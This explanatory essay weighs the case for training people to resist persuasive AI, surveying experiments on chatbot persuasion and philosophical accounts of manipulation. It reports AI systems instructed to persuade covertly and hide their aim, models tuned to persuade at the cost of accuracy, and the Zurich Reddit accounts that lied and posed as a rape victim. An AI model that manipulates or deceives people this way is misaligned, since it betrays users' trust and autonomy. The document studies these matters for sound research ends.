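# Persuasive AI and the case for inoculating people against manipulation

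## The argument for inoculating people against persuasive AI

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most such systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to hold conversations. Since the mid-2020s, researchers have run large experiments on how much conversations with chatbots change people's opinions, mostly about politics. Some researchers and educators have concluded that people should learn to resist AI persuasion before they encounter it, roughly as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. Psychologists call this inoculation and have studied it since 1961.

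Suppose a voter who opposes denser housing in her neighbourhood spends ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot. The chatbot is polite and well informed. It gives her figures on rents, describes cities that loosened their zoning (rules on what can be built where), and answers her worry about parking. By the end she is mildly in favour. Then she sees a notice that the people running the chatbot had instructed it to win her support for denser housing and not to tell her.

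The voter is fictional, but two studies have together recreated her situation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue with people about housing and zoning. They instructed it to raise support for denser housing among people who began as opponents and to lower it among those who began as supporters. If the voter had started out in favour of denser housing, the same chatbot would have argued against it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed a chatbot to hide its purpose and told participants about the instruction after the study.

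It isn't obvious that anything was wrong. The chatbot's figures may all have been accurate, and she could have looked them up or closed the window. Human canvassers do much the same on doorsteps, and if denser housing would be good for her town, her opinion has improved. She is probably bothered because she mistook an advocate for a neutral source, and so never asked what it was leaving out. For Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the objection to covert influence is that its purpose is concealed. But if that were the whole problem, an honest label would have solved it, even if the chatbot had picked every figure to mislead her. Anyone who would still object to that selection needs another explanation of what went wrong.

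Whether someone should have prepared the voter to resist is a separate question. If nothing was wrong with how she was persuaded, preparation might only have led her to reject a good argument. If something was wrong, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the instruction, and training her to cope with it is one of several possible responses.

### The basic terms

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether or not the method is fair. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broad sense suits the housing case better, because we can say that the chatbot persuaded the voter before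 deciding whether its method was fair. We can then call Simon's narrower notion rational persuasion, meaning persuasion by reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject.

Coercion is different. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Kiener defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, as when a robber says "your money or your life". The voter was not coerced, because nobody forced or threatened them.

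Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, and people usually think it is wrong. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a man who has failed to change a woman's mind with reasons and now considers other tactics. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation but would struggle to say what they have in common.

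Inoculation prepares people to resist a persuasive attack by warning them of it and showing them a weakened version together with its refutation. Before the housing conversation, someone might have told the voter that she would hear about a city where rents fell after a zoning reform, and that she should ask what happened to rents in similar cities that didn't reform their zoning. A forewarning only tells people that somebody is about to try to persuade them, without refuting anything in advance. Inoculation against misinformation is also called prebunking, although *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that people use that word loosely for labels and warnings that may not amount to inoculation.

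### The argument in five premises

Calls for inoculation come from several directions. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, want people to get brief explanations of how AI systems produce text, and reminders that the text can be wrong, before they meet misleading content. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes a course in which students run into the failures of AI systems at low stakes, and concedes that nobody has yet tested inoculation theory in this domain. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, recommend prebunking as the "first line of defense" against misinformation in general. Applied to persuasive AI, the reasoning comes to something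 like this:

1. Language models can change many people's views.
2. Much of that influence would be illegitimate or misleading.
3. Preparation can make people more resistant to it.
4. The added resistance would fall mainly on the illegitimate and misleading influence, and would leave good arguments about as persuasive as before.
5. The costs of preparing people are acceptable, and no other remedy makes the preparation unnecessary.

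Therefore, governments, schools and companies should inoculate people against persuasive AI.

Misinformation is false or misleading by definition, so the case for inoculating people against it needs little defense of premise 2. Persuasion can be sound, so the case for inoculating people against persuasive AI has to defend that premise. It also needs a way to help people resist manipulation without also resisting sound persuasion.

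Premise 1 concerns models' capacity to persuade, which may go unused. A model that wins over most of the people who argue with it will change few votes if hardly anybody argues with it. Premise 2 is partly a forecast about who will deploy these models and for what ends. It also assumes that people can tell bad influence from good. El-Sayed and colleagues define both but admit that they are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client then joins a gym, the decision is probably the product of both rational persuasion and manipulation.

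Premise 3, that people can become more resistant, is the easiest of the five to test. It is also easy to satisfy in a useless way, because a voter who stops listening to anyone becomes more resistant.

Premise 5 contains two claims. One is about the downsides of inoculation, which are the time and money it takes and any trust people lose in sources that deserved it. The other is about alternatives. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish measures that work on individuals, such as prebunking, from measures that change the system, such as legislation and transparency standards. They grant that changing the system could be more effective, but note that working on individuals raises fewer problems for free expression and relies less on the goodwill of technology companies. A law that forced the housing chatbot's operators to reveal their instruction would change the system. Premise 5 would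 still hold if such a law worked better than inoculation, provided that evasion or poor enforcement left a good deal of bad influence in place and inoculation reduced what remained.

### If the resistance is indiscriminate

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 4. Suppose a voter has 20 conversations about policy with chatbots over a year. In 12 of them the chatbot makes a sound case, which would bring her closer to the truth, and in 8 it makes a misleading one. Without preparation, she changes her mind half the time. The table compares the results if nobody prepares her, if preparation halves the effect of every argument, and if it halves the effect of only the misleading ones. The numbers are illustrative, and each change of mind counts equally.

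| Preparation | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Halves the effect of all arguments | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Halves the effect of misleading arguments only | 6 | 2 | +4 |

Indiscriminate resistance prevents two bad changes of mind but also three good ones, so the voter ends the year less well informed than she would have been without it.

The result depends on the mix of sound and misleading cases. With 8 sound cases and 12 misleading ones, the unprepared voter ends at −2 and the indiscriminately resistant one at −1, which is an improvement. In general, if the conversations would have had a net effect *N* on how well informed she is, and resistance removes a fraction *r* of all persuasion alike, the remaining effect is (1 − *r*) × *N*. Resistance therefore helps her only when *N* is negative. A defender of inoculation might drop premise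 4 and strengthen premise 2 into the claim that chatbots' arguments do more harm than good overall, but that would support a stronger conclusion than inoculation. If *N* is negative and resistance can't discriminate, the best value of *r* is 1, so the right advice is to ignore chatbots' arguments altogether, and teaching people about particular tricks would be an indirect way to achieve that.

Indiscriminate resistance also protects whatever a person already believes. Komissarov notes that classical inoculation defends existing attitudes against change, and says that his own course instead aims to teach people to judge when an AI system deserves trust. If the voter opposed denser housing because she was mistaken about its effect on rents, defending her existing attitude would protect that mistake.

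Premise 4 requires discernment, the ability to tell misleading messages from sound ones, rather than slightly more doubt about everything. Orchinik and Rand also treat discernment as the goal, and leave how to produce it to further research. An experiment can easily fail to measure it. For example, if a warning halves the housing chatbot's effect, that supports premise 3, but it isn't evidence for premise 4 until someone assesses how sound the chatbot's arguments were or tests the same warning on people who are about to hear a good argument.

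### How experiments measure a change of mind

Most of the evidence about chatbots and opinions comes from one kind of experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a now common form of it. Participants rate a political position on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final opinions.

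Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who borrowed this procedure, ask people whether they support or oppose a policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They reverse the "bad idea" answer so that a higher number always means a more favourable view, then average the three. For example, a voter's answers of 30, 75 and 35 become 30, 25 and 35, which average 30.

Comparing each person's score before and after a chatbot conversation can overstate persuasion, because people's answers vary from one time to the next. Someone who drags the slider to 12 in a moment of irritation will probably land nearer the middle next time, even without talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot always argues against a person's starting opinion, this drift runs in the chatbot's direction and looks like persuasion. Orchinik and Rand, whose chatbots mostly argued that way, caution that their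 overall before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. A randomly chosen control group drifts too, so researchers can subtract its change from the chatbot group's. If both groups start at 40 on average, and the chatbot group finishes at 53 while the control group finishes at 43, the effect is 10 points, not 13.

Some researchers also give the control group a conversation, but on a harmless subject, so that the two groups differ only in what they talked about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used impressions of autumn in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used travel. The precaution mattered more than usual there because half the topics concerned how chatbots should deal with people, and merely using a chatbot might change a person's mind about that.

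A shift of 10 points means that answers moved, on average, by a tenth of the length of the scale. Papers often write this as "10 percentage points", which is easy to misread as one person in ten switching sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest stayed put. The starting point also matters. A voter who goes from 45 to 55 has crossed from opposition to support, while one who goes from 10 to 20 is still firmly against. Simon compares the average shift to entering a bar with a mild dislike of beer and, after talking to the barman, leaving lukewarm about it but still a wine drinker. Other papers report shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sample, the standard deviation before the conversation was about 26 points, so a shift of 10 points would be roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

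Converting such a shift into votes requires a rule for who counts as a yes. Velez and colleagues, who studied opinion on a government basic income of $1,500 a month, counted supporters as votes in favour and everyone neutral or opposed as votes against. In their data, an average shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, or some 12 points out of 100, corresponded to a swing of 21 percentage points in these hypothetical votes. That is much larger than the beer comparison would suggest. The ratio won't carry over to other issues, though, because it depends on how many people are close to the line between no and yes.

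The score is also just a position on a slider, usually recorded minutes after the conversation. To learn whether the change lasts, researchers have to contact the same people again weeks later. The score also doesn't show whether people act on the change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures that separately, by asking participants whether they wish to sign a petition. On a question like zoning, the scale has no correct end, so a shift of 10 points towards denser housing looks the same whether the voter heard a good argument or fell for a bad one. Velez and colleagues stress that these experiments measure what a chatbot can do once a persuasive conversation is under way, not how often people would have one if nobody paid them to.

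## How persuasive language models are in experiments and in ordinary use

In text conversations, the best language models now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear advantage for models over champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the participants had agreed, for pay, to discuss a policy with a stranger for about 15 minutes. When Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot with a hidden agenda to use in daily life for eight weeks, it barely changed their views. Any reading of premise 1, that language models can change many people's views, has to be consistent with both results.

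### What makes a model persuasive

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues to test whether models are more persuasive when they are larger or when they tailor their arguments to what they know about each person, as many people had feared. Giving a model the person's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, gender and party, made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on the 100-point scale. Size mattered more, since a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training on text.

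The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so the big companies couldn't keep persuasive AI to themselves.

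The models' persuasiveness also depended on how their instructions were worded. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points when told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Some subtler techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences and listens without judging. Across more than 91,000 conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

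The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

Models can also shift people's views of real candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Simon, the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, again through relevant facts and evidence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advertisement. But an advertisement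 takes only a few seconds of attention, and a campaign can show it to millions of people who never asked to see it.

### Models against champions

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of language models and human experts in four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, collecting 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments measured participants' opinions on British policies before and after a text conversation, and the control group in each had a non-political chat with ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

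The researchers sought out good human opponents and tried to give them a fair chance. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
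| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance; typically 10,000 conversations over a career | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, returning | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Language models | An instruction to rely on information | About 13 |

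Before coaching, the debaters trailed the models by 4.6 points, give or take 1.5. The highest estimate for any single human was 9.9. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the kind of human.

As part of their coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

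Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about 90 seconds and write about 55 words, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under 2 points either way. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the models' advantage didn't come from some irresistible form of rhetoric. But it offers little protection in practice, since nobody who deploys a chatbot to win an argument has a reason to slow it down.

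The setting may also have made the human persuaders less effective. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the persuaders' messages, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers. The experiments also left out speech and face-to-face meetings, where a canvasser's experience might matter more.

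In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, objects that the result sounds bigger than it is, because donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donation decisions. That seems right, since giving up part of a bonus from the study itself is very different from setting up a monthly payment.

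In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the humans. In the 2025 experiments, people had kept between 36 and 42% of the shift after one month. Most of the change from a single conversation with an AI is therefore temporary, though the effect lasts longer than that of a conversation with an expert.

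### Why people give way

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models are more persuasive than people because they make more checkable claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 per conversation, and a slowed version made about 12. When the AI was slowed, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them or how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

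The number of checkable claims can't fully explain the AI's advantage, though, because coached debaters who made only four or five per conversation tied with a slowed AI that made 12. The restriction also changed both the length and speed of the AI's replies, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Long replies that arrive instantly may leave people less time to think of objections.

It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might strengthen the case a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging any of them. The data fit all three explanations, but changing one's mind would be much more reasonable under some than others. The third seems more worrying given that accurate and inaccurate claims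 were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

Other features of the models may also make them persuasive. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences where a human persuader wrote two. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often and offered practical help, such as the names of vegan brands or of universities to attend. Such help may do more than another argument to persuade someone who already partly wants to eat less meat.

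Another explanation is that people argue back less when they believe they are talking with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant. Those who believed they were talking with an AI used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons in defence of their own position. They also changed their minds more.

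Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, because many participants thought of an AI's position as hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens people's original opinions by making them come up with supporting reasons, so those who don't bother are easier to persuade. Tomaino reports three variations that fit this account. The AI label lost some of its advantage when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

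This effect probably doesn't explain why the champion debaters lost, because nobody told participants in those experiments which partner was an AI. In ordinary use, people generally know that they are talking with a chatbot. If Tomaino is right, they may resist less than those participants did, and the laboratory figures could be too low for that reason. However, choosing when to exercise is a low-stakes question, and people may argue harder with a chatbot that attacks their politics.

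### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment to see how a chatbot influences people when nobody arranges the conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

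The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The covert persuasion swung hypothetical votes by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation swung them by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the covert chatbot's topic because few Americans have fixed views about it and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the figure reached 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations.

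Lack of contact explains only part of the weak result, because the effect was still only about 0.07 among the people the chatbot did reach. A typical covert message had 54 words on basic income within an answer about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but didn't change their minds more.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those it reached was about 0.14. Those people may differ from the rest, so this isn't a clean experimental comparison, but it fits another result from the same project. During the first month, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with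 a chatbot that favoured it. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. If Velez and colleagues had waited a few weeks before measuring the open conversation's effect, the ten-to-one ratio would probably have been smaller.

The paper also suggests that covert persuasion is bad for business. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The difference was roughly an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company might accept these effects if it cared enough about the outcome.

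### Getting people to listen

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. A chatbot may be almost free to run, but it still has to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded using a language model, compared with $100 using traditional methods. That saving would be useful but wouldn't transform politics.

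In the available figures, few people are willing to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions an attempt to interest 8,000 people in such a discussion. Only 73 were willing. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters texted. Even if each worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, with its swing of 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 36 to 71 votes from them.

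Tadepalli also looks for the effects of AI persuasion in the results of elections and influence campaigns. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the midterm spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

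This evidence is weaker than the figures on who replied. An AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation, so its failure is little evidence about chatbots. Many things decide an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. OpenAI's reports began in 2024, when models were much less capable. Still, Tadepalli's examples rule out the possibility that AI persuasion is already so powerful that anyone with a budget can use it to win.

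One case, however, suggests that laboratory tests don't always exaggerate how persuasive AI is, although the audience in that case had already agreed to listen. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users by how often they succeeded. When OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments on similar questions, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The accounts on Reddit lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The Zurich researchers drew widespread criticism.

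Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects, and judges that AI ranks somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and starting movements. The experiments are hard to reconcile with such a low ranking on the narrower task of changing someone's mind in a text conversation.

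### When attention isn't scarce

When a user starts the conversation and asks what to do, getting attention is much less of an obstacle for a chatbot than for a campaign that interrupts strangers. Someone who asks which mortgage to take, or whether a symptom needs a doctor, has already decided to listen. Politics is a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its model Claude in September 2026, in which only 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked whom to vote for. But about 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues more broadly, and hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so even a small share is a lot of conversations. The field experiment provides little evidence about them, because its covert chatbot mostly slipped its arguments into conversations about other things.

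Small effects can also matter when they all push in the same direction. If a referendum is heading for 50.4% against 49.6%, moving one voter in a hundred from the larger side to the smaller would reverse the result. A company could attempt this by changing a single instruction to a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues point out that such a change has to show up in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. They also expect smaller effects on subjects where opinions are more settled than on basic income.

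Sometimes a persuader needs to convince only one person, so a fraudster who can write to thousands of people can profit even if very few reply. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies.

Researchers have little idea whether a chatbot's influence would accumulate over years of conversation with the same person. The participants in the contest with the debaters were talking with strangers, and Velez and colleagues followed people for about three months. In their data, the covert persuasion seemed to have more effect on people who already trusted the chatbot, though the difference could be chance. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that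 people's convictions were slow to change even after repeated AI-generated arguments, but also that people with more trust in language models were easier to persuade. If long acquaintance increases trust, an experiment of a few weeks could miss most of the effect.

Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim about what language models can do. A model can shift a willing person's opinion by around 10 points out of 100 in a quarter of an hour, and some of that shift can last for months. There is no good evidence yet that models are changing the political views of whole populations, and the best field experiment suggests that doing so covertly would be hard. If fewer than 2% of voters reply to a campaign's chatbot, a programme that trains every voter to resist it will mostly train people who would have ignored the chatbot anyway. People who regularly ask a chatbot for advice on their health, money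 or vote have more to gain from training, as long as they can still take good advice afterwards.

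## What makes influence manipulative

Premise 2 of the case for inoculation is that much of the influence language models have would be illegitimate or misleading. Lies clearly fit that description, but influence like the housing chatbot's is harder to classify. It needn't contain any false statements, and some people would call it manipulation while others would call it advocacy. Philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen accounts of the difference, none of which is generally accepted, and whether the housing chatbot did anything wrong depends partly on which one we accept.

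The usual test cases come from ordinary life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y and he has run out of reasons to offer her. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, charm her, convince her that her friends will reject her if she does Y, play up some aspect of Y that frightens her, or make it clear that he'll sulk. The entry lists ten such tactics and grants that people may disagree about whether some of them are manipulative. If Y is seriously immoral, for instance, it may be fair to make Tonya feel guilty about wanting to do it.

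### Going around a person's reason

Rational persuasion works through a person's judgement, so perhaps manipulation is influence that bypasses it. By that definition, Irving never manipulates Tonya, because every one of his tactics gives her something to think about. The best example in favour of the definition is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes cinemagoers buy Coke without considering whether they want one. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't do this.

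*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) offers a political counterexample to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. A presidential candidate needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he seriously doubts that God exists. The voters infer that he is like them, which gives them an apparent reason to vote for him, and they do. He relies on their reason, since the quotations would be useless with an audience that couldn't draw the inference.

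A defender can instead claim that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it. This covers officials who frighten the public before they introduce a security bill, so that people are too anxious to weigh it properly. Gorin thinks this broader claim fails too. He imagines a man called Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the strongest arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and takes his own life. In Gorin's view, James manipulates Jacques even though he doesn't frighten or confuse him and Jacques reasons as well as he ever has.

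Gorin adds a case that involves no error, because one could reply that Jacques was wrong to see atheism as a reason for suicide and that James exploited the error. In the new case, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments in the meantime, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told her was true and useful. If she later found his diary, she would probably still say that he had been manipulating her. One could object that he was only preparing to manipulate her, but the cases of the candidate and the cousin are enough to show that a person can reason well while somebody else uses that reasoning against them.

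### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". On their definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are manipulated when someone influences them in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

For example, the encyclopedia mentions evidence that an operation appeals to more patients when the doctor says that 90% survive it than when the doctor says that 10% die. The two figures describe the same risk, and a patient is unlikely to notice that the wording made a difference. In Gorin's version, a ninety-year-old woman demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. Knowing that it will put her off, he truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and she declines.

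Some people defend this kind of framing on the grounds that a doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. Even a doctor who gives both has to say one first. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He uses the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Likewise, every description has some slant, but that doesn't entitle a doctor to pick the slant that gets the decision he wants.

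The hardest case for this view is a guilt trip that everyone can see. If Irving reminds Tonya of everything he has done for her and then sighs, she may know exactly what he is doing and what he wants, and still give in. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports that Susser and colleagues respond that open influence of this kind is either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Keeping the definition this way seems hard to justify, because a sigh isn't a threat of force, and if we call it persuasion, we still need another word for what is wrong with it.

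Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This account fits the housing chatbot and Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while working to destroy him. But it doesn't fit a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because they know what she wants.

### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a manipulator as someone who tries to lead another person astray. Noggle starts from the idea that our mental states have standards to meet. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. We should most want to do what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw our attention to what matters in it. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Lying is one of many ways to do this.

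Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he knows that she gives in more easily when she is anxious. He may be telling the truth, and he may be open about wanting to see his own family. On Noggle's account, this is still manipulation because Jack is trying to make an irrelevant fact weigh heavily in her decision. The account also covers the visible guilt trip, provided that Irving thinks Tonya has little to feel guilty about. And it explains why the same technique can be innocent elsewhere. Someone who vividly describes starving children to a person who has given them too little thought is trying to bring that person's feelings closer to what they should be.

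Whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer accepts. Noggle bases this on an analogy with lying. If I tell you something I believe, I haven't lied to you, even if it turns out to be false. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up fear of another race isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, but adds that such a person can be criticized on many other grounds.

Werner gives the example of a man called Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's fears whenever it suits him. Because he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, this definition wrongly implies that he never manipulates anyone. Using the correct ideals instead of the influencer's would fix this, but it would also count honest mistakes as manipulation, such as when a woman passes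 on a false rumour that she believes.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* also describes two cases that involve no trickery. In the first, a terrible cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In the second, a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. She seems to have manipulated them, even though they believe what she said about the environment for good reasons.

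### Pressure

Mark's threat suggests that manipulation might be pressure short of coercion. In an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that he'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, so he didn't coerce her, and he didn't persuade her with reasons either. Peer pressure and nagging also fall between coercion and persuasion.

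Pressure can't account for all manipulation, because Iago puts no pressure on Othello, and a doctor who quotes a survival rate puts none on the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

### Not caring about reasons

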